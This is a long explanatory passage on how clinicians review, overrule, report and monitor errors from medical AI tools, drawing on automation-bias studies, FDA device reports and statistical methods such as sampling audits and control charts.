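In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether radiologists recognise a wrong suggestion. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade of suspicion for breast images. Each mammogram was shown with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

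When the AI suggested the correct category for a mammogram, radiologists at every level of experience chose that category about 80% of the time. When the suggestion was wrong, as it was for 12 mammograms, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

These figures don't show how often radiologists follow wrong suggestions in practice. The researchers' simulated AI system was wrong on 30% of the last 40 mammograms, far more often than a usable product would be. Frequent errors might have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work, but the radiologists may also have taken less care because no patient depended on their answers. They saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 with wrong suggestions they would have got right alone. Some wrong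 categories would not have affected the patient, since BI-RADS 1 and 2 both lead back to routine screening. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats findings from simulated reading experiments as signals that need further testing.

In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 scans, both with and without AI. The table shows how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

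| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Very experienced readers did not change their ratings in the aneurysm experiment, but those in the mammography experiment did badly. The type of output may explain part of the difference. An expert can inspect the vessel that an aneurysm mark points to, whereas a category for a whole mammogram gives the reader nothing specific to check. The difference could also be partly due to chance, since there were only 30 ratings per group.

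People can follow wrong suggestions even when they have the skill to do the task themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) describe their earlier experiment with a simple visual task. Participants did the task well on their own, and the AI's errors were easy to see, but with the AI they made mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. They kept making the same kind of mistake when they no longer had the AI's help.

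Checking an output also takes skill, which may decline when clinicians use AI routinely. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. Before doctors began using AI routinely, they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations done without it. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of such examinations. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them could account for the fall. AHRQ raises a related concern about AI scribes. People remember what they write better than what they only read, so a doctor who uses a scribe may later recall less of the consultation to check the note against.

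### Errors that survive editing

Clinicians may miss errors in AI-written text even when they edit it. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial published as a preprint on medRxiv. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to two groups. Staff assembled the first group's discharge documents from standard templates. For the second group, a language model running on the hospital's own computers drafted the documents and a doctor reviewed them. The analysis covers 117 children, 59 with standard documents and 58 with AI drafts.

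Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They were much better at removing unsupported statements than at correcting abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

| Error in the draft | Total | Corrected | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

Overall, the doctors caught 24 of 44 errors (55%), close to the 60% assumed in the running example, but the rate differed widely between the two types of error. Yesil's explanation is that an unsupported claim stands out, whereas a false expansion of an abbreviation looks plausible. For instance, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and either reads naturally in a medical history.

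No discrepancy in the 117 final records was rated seriously consequential, and families understood the documents equally well in both groups. The remaining errors therefore seem to have done little harm. This may not hold elsewhere, because the trial took place in one department and the analysis leaves out 36 of the 153 children. A doctor who overlooks a harmless expansion could also overlook a dangerous one, since both look like ordinary text. The number of edits also does not show whether a record is safe, because a doctor can correct several sentences in a draft and still miss a serious error.

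### Time to check

Hospitals often buy AI tools to save time, but checking the outputs carefully uses up some of that time. AHRQ notes that automation bias is worse under time pressure and heavy workload, which are the conditions these tools are meant to relieve.

Six emergency physicians at a South Korean hospital wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, with and without drafts from a language model. The drafts cut the median writing time from 69.5 to 32 seconds. According to the Journal of Urgent Care Medicine, the notes written with AI scored higher than the manual ones for completeness, correctness, conciseness and usefulness. But the edited notes scored lower for completeness than the unedited drafts (4.23 versus 4.34 out of 5), apparently because the physicians had cut some material that the raters valued. Thirty-two seconds is enough to read and tidy a short note, but leaves little time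 to compare it with the patient's record.

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a trial in which 17 physicians at Kyoto University Hospital wrote discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished each summary an average of 59 seconds faster than those who started from scratch, but the saving was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower. They were slower on referrals. The Korean and Japanese times don't show how many errors the physicians found, so a hospital can't tell from speed alone whether its staff are working efficiently or checking too little.

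Clinicians can misjudge how much time AI saves them. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital physicians received AI drafts summarising their patients' stays. More than 65% thought the drafts saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and could be due to chance. If managers rely on physicians' impressions and assign them more patients, physicians may have too little time to check the drafts.

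The Stanford physicians also rated 100 of the summaries for safety. They found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%, and judged that 88% had no potential for harm. Omissions, the most common fault, are also slow to check because the clinician has to go back to the record.

Some errors involve only a single word. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* reports findings from Healthwatch England, which represents patients in the public health system. In one case, a scan showed "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the nerves' protective coating. The AI tool recorded that the patient had demyelination, a condition linked to multiple sclerosis. Patients are finding errors like this, and advocates warn that overworked clinicians sign notes without reading every line.

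### The cost of overruling the tool

A clinician who recognises a wrong output still has to reject it. In an example from Toro-Tobon and colleagues, a specialist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overruling it means reassuring the patient and documenting why no biopsy is needed. If the tool later proves right, the patient has suffered a delay and the specialist may be liable for it.

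Liability could change whether a doctor overrules a flag. If missing a cancer is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, and p is the probability that the flag is right, overruling is better for the patient when 9p < 1 − p, or p is below 10%. If fear of a lawsuit doubles the weight the doctor gives to a missed cancer, the doctor overrules only when 18p < 1 − p, or p is below about 5%. Patients whose flags have a 5% to 10% chance of being right then get a biopsy they would be better off without.

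Christopher Myers, a business professor at Johns Hopkins, and two co-authors cite research in which people consistently considered physicians more liable than hospitals, vendors or regulators for harm involving AI, according to a summary of their article in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*. Doctors can be at fault for following wrong advice or for ignoring correct advice, often without knowing how the tool produced it.

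Clinicians do not always defer to AI, however. In the Nairobi trial, they only had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, and they sometimes ignored sound advice completely. The pressure to follow a tool therefore depends on how much effort it takes to overrule it. A hospital that requires a written justification for overruling the tool, but none for following it, makes clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice.

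A clinician or other reviewer can recognise an error, decide to correct it and still fail to do so. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, a post on the blog rationals, describes a healthy man in London who was invited to a diabetic eye screening in 2025. An AI tool called Annie had summarised his hospital visit for tonsillitis as probable heart disease and added type 2 diabetes and a list of medicines. The staff member who reviewed the summary noticed problems and prepared a corrected version, but became distracted and saved the original. A nurse discovered the mistake at a routine blood test. The health service called the mistake a one-off human error.

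### The debate over clinician review

In a 2024 JAMA commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argue that people are prone to error and that hospitals can't depend on their vigilance to keep AI safe. They propose design strategies to make vigilance more effective. Toro-Tobon and colleagues go further, arguing that "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention and can't reliably detect errors in complex systems.

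The main counterargument is that clinicians who use AI often do better on average than those who don't. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 participants, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard double reading. AI also reduced their reading workload by 44%. Sánchez reports that cancers appearing between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so the extra detections did not come with more missed cancers. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, AI raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. For language models, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite meta-analyses in which assisted clinicians had better average results on several measures of diagnosis, although effects varied and publication bias remained a concern.

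These results don't refute the critics, because assistance can raise average accuracy even if clinicians are poor at catching errors. Suppose a doctor is right in 75% of cases alone, 90% when the AI is right and 25% when it is wrong. If e is the AI's error rate, the doctor's accuracy with AI is:

accuracy with AI = 90% × (1 − e) + 25% × e

The doctor's average accuracy with the AI exceeds 75% whenever the AI is wrong in less than about 23% of cases. At an error rate of 5%, it rises to almost 87%, although the doctor is still wrong in three-quarters of the cases where the AI is wrong. Judged only on average accuracy, a trial with this result would be a success, and patients as a group would benefit. But the result would not show that the doctor's review was catching the AI's errors.

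Comparing the clinician-AI pair with the AI alone better shows what review adds. In a trial that Sánchez cites, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians either did not get the same answers from the model or rejected many good ones. The result shows that adding a clinician can lower performance, but not that hospitals should let the model work alone. Written cases favour the model, since someone has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts.

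Toro-Tobon and colleagues are right that review is not a failsafe, but it still has value. Without it, all 44 errors in the discharge drafts would have reached the final documents, instead of 20. A hospital can estimate what share of each type of error review catches, and should then decide whether the errors that get through are acceptable. If they aren't, asking clinicians to be more careful is unlikely to be enough.

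### Recording a judgment before seeing the output

One proposed remedy is for clinicians to write down their opinion before seeing the AI's. Sánchez describes good use of AI similarly: the clinician forms hypotheses first, treats the output as one piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. He presents this as a framework, not as a finding. This order should help most against errors of omission, because a missing flag can't make radiologists stop searching a scan early if they finish the search before seeing the AI's output.

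A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), which Bokov and colleagues cite, tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. The trial doesn't establish that clinicians are better at rejecting wrong outputs if they form their own opinion before seeing the AI's.

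Other evidence suggests that answering before seeing the AI's output gives clinicians only limited protection. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians answered alone first but often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. Recording clinicians' first opinions at least shows when they change them, so a hospital can require a second look whenever a clinician abandons a finding after seeing the output.

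### Warning users about errors

Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments. Participants imagined they were clinicians and classified pictures of tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether dark or light cells were more common. They classified 60 samples with help from a simulated AI that repeatedly made the same type of error, then 25 without help.

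In the first experiment, some of the 175 students learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others learned that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest received no information about its accuracy. Students who heard about the errors were less likely to follow wrong suggestions and to copy the AI's bias later, even though the two descriptions were equivalent. In the second experiment, a general warning about possible errors and bias also reduced copying.

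The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. The warning again gave some protection, but people with AI support still made more errors than people without it. The task was easy to do unaided, so correct AI advice could help little, while wrong advice could still cause errors. Correct advice may help more in clinical work, where its benefits could make up for more of these errors. The participants also did not use the AI for months, as clinicians do, and a warning that appears every day may lose its effect.

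Hospitals can still apply the result on framing with almost no effort. For the tool in the running example, "misses 1 bleed in 10" is likely to make users more careful than "90% sensitivity", although both give the same information.

### Practising on wrong outputs

Teaching clinicians about AI in general does not seem to be enough. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Dratsch's other suggestions, in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), include showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Accountability may encourage users to check outputs, but it could also make them more inclined to agree with the tool if they expect more blame for overruling a correct output than for following a wrong one.

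One approach is to let clinicians practise on outputs known to be wrong. Myers and his co-authors recommend simulation training, in which mistakes do not harm patients. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early on were less likely to follow its advice. In the mammography experiment's training, by contrast, the first 10 suggestions were all correct. Early failures can also make people too reluctant to use the tool, so a practice set should include correct outputs that look doubtful, and feedback should cover both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected outputs.

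Practice sessions can also show which errors staff miss. If one radiologist catches 12 of 20 wrong outputs, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. A department would need to pool results from several people to get a useful estimate, and would need even more cases to estimate the rates for missed bleeds and false alarms separately. The estimate may also overstate how many errors staff catch in daily work, because people who know that a session contains errors look for them.

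Improving a single step has a limited effect on how many errors review catches. If practice raised the share of errors that clinicians recognise from 88% to 95% and the other three steps stayed the same, review would catch 65% of the 55 errors in the running example and miss 19 instead of 22. If the hospital also gave staff enough time to check 95% of the outputs they doubted, review would miss 17.

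## Feedback and error reports from users

In the running example, clinicians catch 33 of the tool's 55 errors. That protects those patients, but the hospital and the maker learn about an error only if the clinician leaves a record and someone reads it. The channels for this differ in how much effort they take and how much information they provide.

| Channel | What it records | Who reads it | What the reporter hears back |
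|---|---|---|---|
| Button beside the output | An objection, perhaps with a comment | The vendor or the hospital's AI team, depending on the set-up | Nothing, unless someone has the job of replying |
| Edits to AI text | The difference between the draft and the final text | Nobody, unless someone compares the versions | Nothing |
| Reason for overruling the tool | The clinician's decision and a short explanation | Whoever reviews the tool locally | Nothing, unless the hospital shares the results |
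| Hospital incident report | The event and its effect on the patient | Safety staff and the department | The outcome of the local review, if staff share it |
| Report to the manufacturer | The fault as the user describes it | The maker's support and safety staff | Requests for details, perhaps an explanation or a fix |
| Report to a regulator or safety body | The event, the product and the suspected problem | The organisation's own staff | Anything from nothing to the findings of an investigation |

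Pressing a button is the easiest way for users to report a problem. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, a blog post by the consultancy Hardian Health, recommends a one-click button inside each product, connected directly to the regulator's reporting forms. A click alone shows only that someone objected to something, so the button should at least attach the output and the case automatically. If the report goes only to the vendor, the hospital may never hear about the problem.

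Edits take no extra effort, but they are hard to interpret because a doctor may change a sentence that is wrong, unclear or not to their taste. Edits also reveal only the errors that the doctor found. In the trial of discharge documents described earlier, a log of the doctors' edits would omit the 20 errors they left in place.

A recorded reason for overruling the tool is more informative because it links an objection to a particular output. Clinicians can choose a reason in a few seconds from a short list, such as "normal structure", "poor image" or "patient outside intended use". A longer form would discourage them from overruling the tool.

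For more serious events, the Royal College of Radiologists tells British hospitals to use their normal incident system and to notify the national regulator through its Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the vendor is involved. The College defines an adverse incident as an event that injured or almost injured someone, or that affected their diagnosis or treatment. This covers near misses, but not a false alarm that a radiologist quickly dismisses. Most of the errors in the running example are false alarms, so few would be reported this way. The College also recommends discussing AI errors at departmental learning meetings and using its national registry to find other hospitals with the same tool, because an error that seems isolated at one hospital may be common across several.

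### What a usable report contains

Someone who was not there has to be able to work out what happened. For that, a report needs five things:

- **The case.** An identifier that lets an authorised reviewer open the scan or record, with the date and the place.
- **The output as shown.** A copy of the screen, including any warning or confidence level. Running the scan again later may give a different result.
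- **The software version.** Without it, nobody can tell whether a later update fixed the fault or introduced it.
- **What the clinician believed instead.** "Wrong flag" is less useful than "the marked strip is the normal membrane between the halves of the brain".
- **How the truth was later established.** A follow-up scan, a pathology result or an expert review shows whether the tool or the clinician was right.

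*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received version updates. British rules require hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and the year it was installed. If the vendor released an update in April, the year alone does not show which version analysed a scan in March.

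When a clinician reports a suspected AI error, the correct answer is usually still unknown, so someone has to reopen the report once the answer is available. Until then, the report records a disagreement between the clinician and the AI rather than a confirmed error.

Existing reports often lack much more basic information. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports to the FDA about AI devices and compared them with device reports in general.

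| Missing information | AI device reports | Device reports in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The counts in the paper give about 65% rather than 73%, which is still well above the general figure. These gaps are hard to fill later. In one report about a blood glucose monitor, the maker noted that it had tried several times to contact the user and got no response.

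### From 55 errors to three reports

Users report only the errors they notice, and only some of those. The expected number of reports is:

reports = errors × share noticed × share of noticed errors reported

If clinicians notice 60% of the 55 errors and report 10% of those they notice, the hospital receives 55 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 3.3 reports for every 1,000 scans. Both percentages are assumptions, but the calculation shows how easily most errors can go unreported. About 30 more errors are known only to the clinicians who corrected them. The remaining 22 leave no trace because the clinician agreed with the tool. Clinicians miss these errors for the reasons given in the previous section.

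*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a systematic review, lists three reasons why known errors go unreported for medical devices in general: staff don't connect the event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work in a culture where people rarely report. A radiologist who has already corrected a false alarm may also see little point in reporting it.

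The few reports can mislead the hospital about the tool's errors. Suppose clinicians notice 31 of the 45 false alarms but only 2 of the 10 missed bleeds. At a reporting rate of 10%, the hospital receives about three reports of false alarms per 1,000 scans, but only one report of a missed bleed per 5,000. Clinicians may be more likely to report a missed bleed than a false alarm, which would narrow the gap, but they cannot report one they haven't seen. Some reports will also be mistaken. If clinicians wrongly overrule 19 correct outputs and report 10% of those too, about two of every five reports describe an error that the tool did not make.

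Trends in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. If a software update doubled the errors to 110, but clinicians trusted the tool more and noticed only half as large a share of them, the average number of reports would stay at 3.3. If a staff meeting tripled the reporting rate, the number of reports would triple without any change in the tool. Reports also vary by chance. With an average of 3.3, about one in ten batches of 1,000 scans would produce either no reports or more than six.

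A tool can be useless without anyone reporting it. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical triage product that doctors find unhelpful and ignore. The doctors don't regard this as a malfunction, so neither the maker nor the regulator finds out.

### ECRI's survey and reporting network

In August 2026, ECRI (2026), an American non-profit organisation that investigates the safety of medical technology, published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Of these, 31% said they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% said they had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

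The survey can't show how often AI tools are wrong. Even if ECRI had chosen its 124 respondents at random, the 31% figure would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. ECRI does not explain how it recruited them, and people interested in AI errors may have been more likely to answer. Most respondents manage safety rather than read scans or write notes, so they may hear about errors only when someone reports them. The most revealing result is therefore that 35% were unsure, because it means that many of the people responsible for safety could not tell whether their organisation had a problem.

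ECRI widened its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service that has accepted reports about medical devices since 1972. Health workers and organisations can now use it to report suspected AI errors, incorrect outputs and unsafe behaviour, including errors caught before they reached a patient. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the person who submitted it what they found. When they identify a hazard, ECRI alerts manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators. Hearing back could encourage people to report again, but the network still depends on someone noticing the error.

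### What reports to the FDA show

The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals have to report certain serious events, while individual clinicians and patients may report problems voluntarily. In the most recent count, published in February 2026 in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of 1,357 AI devices. Only about 115 of them (8%) mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming.

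A report about an AI device may have nothing to do with its AI. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and found that AI might have contributed to the reported problem in 108 (25%). Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

Most reports describe malfunctions rather than injuries. Of the 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in Babic and colleagues' study, 857 were classed as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both deaths involved users of a blood glucose monitor, and neither report attributed the death to the device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* similarly found 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death in a set of 691 devices.

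Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports, of which 16% described actual harm and only 4% described a near miss. Clinicians probably catch far more errors than go on to harm patients, so the low figure suggests that they seldom report the ones they catch.

The reports also come from a small number of products. In Babic and colleagues' study, 594 of the 943 reports (63%) concerned either a laboratory system that identifies microbes or the glucose monitor. The paper attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but in its table the four largest product categories account for only 82%. Few of the reports concern diagnostic imaging. The table lists two reports for the category that covers most triage software. Hardian Health found none for the same category, which it says includes 83 products.

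Given the error rates in published studies, so few reports cannot mean that triage tools almost never fail. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. They found no reports or safety notices for 826, including 22 of the 43 recalled devices, so a device with a clean record may still be faulty. The search relied on product and company names and may have missed some reports.

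A large number of reports is just as hard to interpret, because the database does not show how often people use each device. Reuters describes a navigation system for sinus surgery that had eight reports in about three years before its maker added AI, and at least 100 in the years after. Reports may have increased because the product became worse, surgeons used it more, or users became more willing to report problems. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, told Reuters there is no credible evidence linking the AI to any injury.

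### What the forms cannot capture

Some faults can't be seen in any single case. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% probability of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The device is badly calibrated, but no individual result proves it. The same is true of a tool that misses more bleeds in older patients than in younger ones. A form for reporting what happened to one patient is not suited to describing either fault.

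The form's categories can also hide the cause of an error. One patient received a negative result from software that models blood flow in the heart, and a later scan showed the result was wrong. The database lists the event as an injury, but the maker traced the mistake to an analyst rather than the software. Babic and colleagues note that the database has no systematic way to separate such human errors from faults in the device.

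The standard terms for device problems are broad. In openFDA, the FDA's public data service, the most common term in reports from June to early October 2026 was "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", which was used about 250,000 times across all medical devices. It could apply to both a missed bleed and a faulty glucose reading. The label for problems with no appropriate term was used about 13,000 times.

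In April 2026, the FDA refused a request to exempt some radiology AI, including triage software, from review before sale. Its reasons included the limitations of monitoring products after they go on sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

### When feedback becomes training data

Developers can use feedback to retrain a tool, treating the clinician's final report as the correct answer. But the clinician saw the tool's output before writing the report. If a wrong output persuaded the clinician, the mistake is labelled as correct in the training data. Such *contaminated labels* also make the tool look better than it is when it is tested against them.

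Suppose clinicians in the running example accept every correct output and fix 60% of each kind of error. Their reports then contain 18 bleeds that don't exist and omit 4 that do. The table shows the tool's results when measured against the truth and when measured against those reports.

| | Against the truth | Against clinicians' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 100 | 114 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95% |
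| Specificity | 95% | 97% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 80% |

The tool has not changed, but every measure has improved. Retraining on these reports would make matters worse, because all 22 wrong labels match the tool's existing errors and would teach it to keep making them. Mistakes that clinicians made independently would partly cancel out.

Something similar can happen in practice with text. In an evaluation at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, summarised by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, reviewers found actively harmful advice from a language model in 115 of 1,469 visits, and in 67 of those the advice appeared in the final record. A developer who treated the final records as correct would train the next model on harmful advice that a clinician seemed to have approved.

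Training only on the errors that users report avoids some of these labels but creates a different bias. If almost all the reports concern false alarms, the tool learns mainly to raise fewer flags and may then miss more bleeds. Outcomes can also mislead. A correct sepsis warning may lead to early treatment that prevents sepsis, and the warning then looks like a false alarm in the record.

Software that sorts safety reports faces the same problem. *MADE* (2026) provides FDA device reports for training such software, and warns that some of the labels come from manufacturers, who may have an interest in how a problem is described. Only one person appears to have labelled each report, so it is unknown how often a second person would have agreed.

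### Independent review of a random sample

To find errors that nobody reports, a hospital can have experts review randomly chosen cases. The reviewers should first assess each case without seeing the tool's output or the original report, since either could influence them. They then compare their answer with both, using follow-up scans or pathology results where these exist.

In the running example, if clinicians wrongly overrule 19 correct outputs, they agree with the tool on 948 of 1,000 scans, and 22 of those shared answers are wrong. A review of 200 of the 948, chosen at random, would find about five errors, which scales up to an estimate of 24. The estimate is rough, since the sample could easily contain two errors or eight, but it improves as the hospital reviews more scans. User reports cannot provide such an estimate because they contain none of these shared errors.

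Missed bleeds are the hardest errors to find by sampling. Only 4 of the 22 shared errors are missed bleeds, so a sample of 200 scans would contain about one. The hospital can take more of its sample from unflagged scans, as long as it corrects for this when calculating the overall error rate. At five minutes a scan, reviewing 200 scans takes nearly 17 hours of expert time, so most hospitals would have to spread the work over months or share it with others that use the same tool.

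The reviewed cases are also safer for retraining, because the tool did not influence their labels. The developer should set some aside for testing, since a tool tends to do well on cases it has trained on. User reports can help reviewers decide where else to look. If a radiologist reports that the tool missed a thin bleed against the skull, reviewers can search past scans for similar bleeds and check whether the tool missed those too.

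## Monitoring outputs and usage over time

Experts may need months to review a few hundred randomly chosen scans, but a software update can change a tool overnight. Between reviews, a hospital can track figures its computers collect on every case. The Royal College of Radiologists calls this *monitoring*, as distinct from *evaluation*, which tests a tool before or at its introduction, and *auditing*, which periodically compares a set of outputs with a reference standard.

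### People, process and product

The College divides monitoring into three areas and asks each department to put one person in charge of it.

| Area | The College's question | What a hospital can measure |
|---|---|---|
| People | Do all users use the tool as clinically intended? | Who opens the output, how long they look, how often they accept or overrule it, and for which patients |
| Process | Does the tool process all the relevant images and return results promptly? | Eligible scans without a result, failed cases, processing time |
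| Product | Does the tool detect findings accurately? | Flag rate, disagreement with reports, accuracy by scanner and patient group |

Process and product concern the tool, while people concerns its use. A hospital has to monitor the two separately because a problem with use may not change the tool's performance figures. In a hypothetical case from the College, a child with a brain bleed has a head scan in a hospital whose triage tool is only for adults. The radiographer notices the abnormality but doesn't alert anyone, assuming the tool will move the scan up the queue. The radiologist finds the bleed several hours later. This delay would not show up in the tool's sensitivity in adults or its processing times.

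Process failures are the easiest to count, since software can detect them without knowing the diagnosis. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* reports figures from the Montreal Heart Institute, which runs three models on X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the platform handled 413 studies and started 607 jobs, each an attempt by one model to process one study. Of these jobs, 92 (15%) failed.

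All 92 failures occurred because the studies contained no images of the type the models needed, and the platform rejected them before any model ran. The failure rate therefore does not measure the models' reliability. The hospital needs a better rule for selecting studies, not a better model. More than one model can run on the same study, so the 92 failures may come from far fewer than 92 studies. A hospital that tracks failures should count both jobs and studies and, as this platform does, record the reason for each failure.

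### Measures that need no reference standard

*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) separates direct monitoring, which measures performance, from indirect monitoring, which looks for changes that might affect it. A hospital can look for changes in inputs and outputs without waiting to learn the right answers. But Andersen and colleagues warn that such changes have a highly unpredictable relation to performance, so staff may not know whether to act on them.

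The flag rate, the share of scans that the tool flags, is a good example. It depends on the patients as well as on the tool:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

In the running example, the flag rate is 10% × 90% + 90% × 5%, or 13.5%. If the hospital opens a trauma unit and the share of patients with a bleed rises to 15%, the flag rate rises to 17.8%, although the tool works as before. The flag rate can also stay the same while the tool gets worse. If the tool flagged only 70 of the 100 bleeds and 65 of the 900 clear scans, it would still flag 135 scans but miss 30 bleeds instead of 10.

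Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, divide the causes of drift according to what has changed:

- how common the condition is, as when a trauma unit opens
- the inputs, as when a new scanner produces sharper images
- the relationship between the inputs and the condition

One example of a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes involves software that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. If a hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low pressure, a patient's past medication no longer predicts future pressure in the same way. Each input may still look normal, so the hospital needs data on patient outcomes to detect the change.

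Sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and calibration all require a reference standard, which may be available late or never. Breaking results down by scanner or patient group requires more data. Suppose 20 of the 100 bleeds in the running example come from a new scanner, and the tool flags 14 of those and 76 of the other 80. Overall sensitivity is still 90%, but it is 70% on the new scanner and 95% elsewhere. With only 20 bleeds, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on the new scanner runs from about 48% to 85%. The College encourages departments to contribute to national or multicentre studies of differences between patient groups, because a single department would rarely have enough cases.

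### Control charts

Any monthly figure goes up and down by chance. A *control chart* plots the figure over time, with limits that show how much variation to expect if nothing has changed. Feng and colleagues borrow the method from industrial quality control, where ordinary variation is called "common-cause" and an unexpected change in the system is called "special-cause". A point outside the limits is a reason to look for a special cause, although chance alone will occasionally produce such a point.

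The College illustrates a worrying trend with a disagreement rate between AI and radiologists that rises from 3% to 8% between two audits. It suggests reviewing the affected cases and monitoring more closely until the department understands the cause. Whether a control chart would detect this rise depends on the number of cases. If p is the usual disagreement rate and n is the number of cases per month, the usual upper limit is three standard deviations above p:

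upper limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 cases a month, one standard deviation is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 100), or 1.7 percentage points, and the limit is 8.1%. A month with eight disagreements falls just below the limit, so the chart does not flag the rise. With 400 cases, one standard deviation is 0.85 points and the limit is 5.6%, or about 22 disagreements. At a rate of 8%, the department would expect 32, so the chart would flag the rise.

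The monthly count also varies after the rate has risen, so a small department may not detect the rise until a later month. A lower limit would make earlier detection more likely but would cause more false alarms. The table compares the options, assuming that cases are independent.

| Cases per month | Limit | Chance of an alarm in a month if the true rate is 8% | False alarms if the true rate is still 3% |
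|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.1% (three standard deviations) | 41% | 1 month in 310 |
| 100 | 6.4% (two standard deviations) | 70% | 1 month in 32 |
| 400 | 5.6% (three standard deviations) | 97% | 1 month in 380 |

A hospital may track many figures, and false alarms add up across charts. With 20 charts like the one in the first row, each giving one false alarm in 310 months, it would get one about every 16 months. With the lower limit, it would get one about every seven weeks, and staff could come to ignore the charts' alarms just as they ignore useless alerts about patients.

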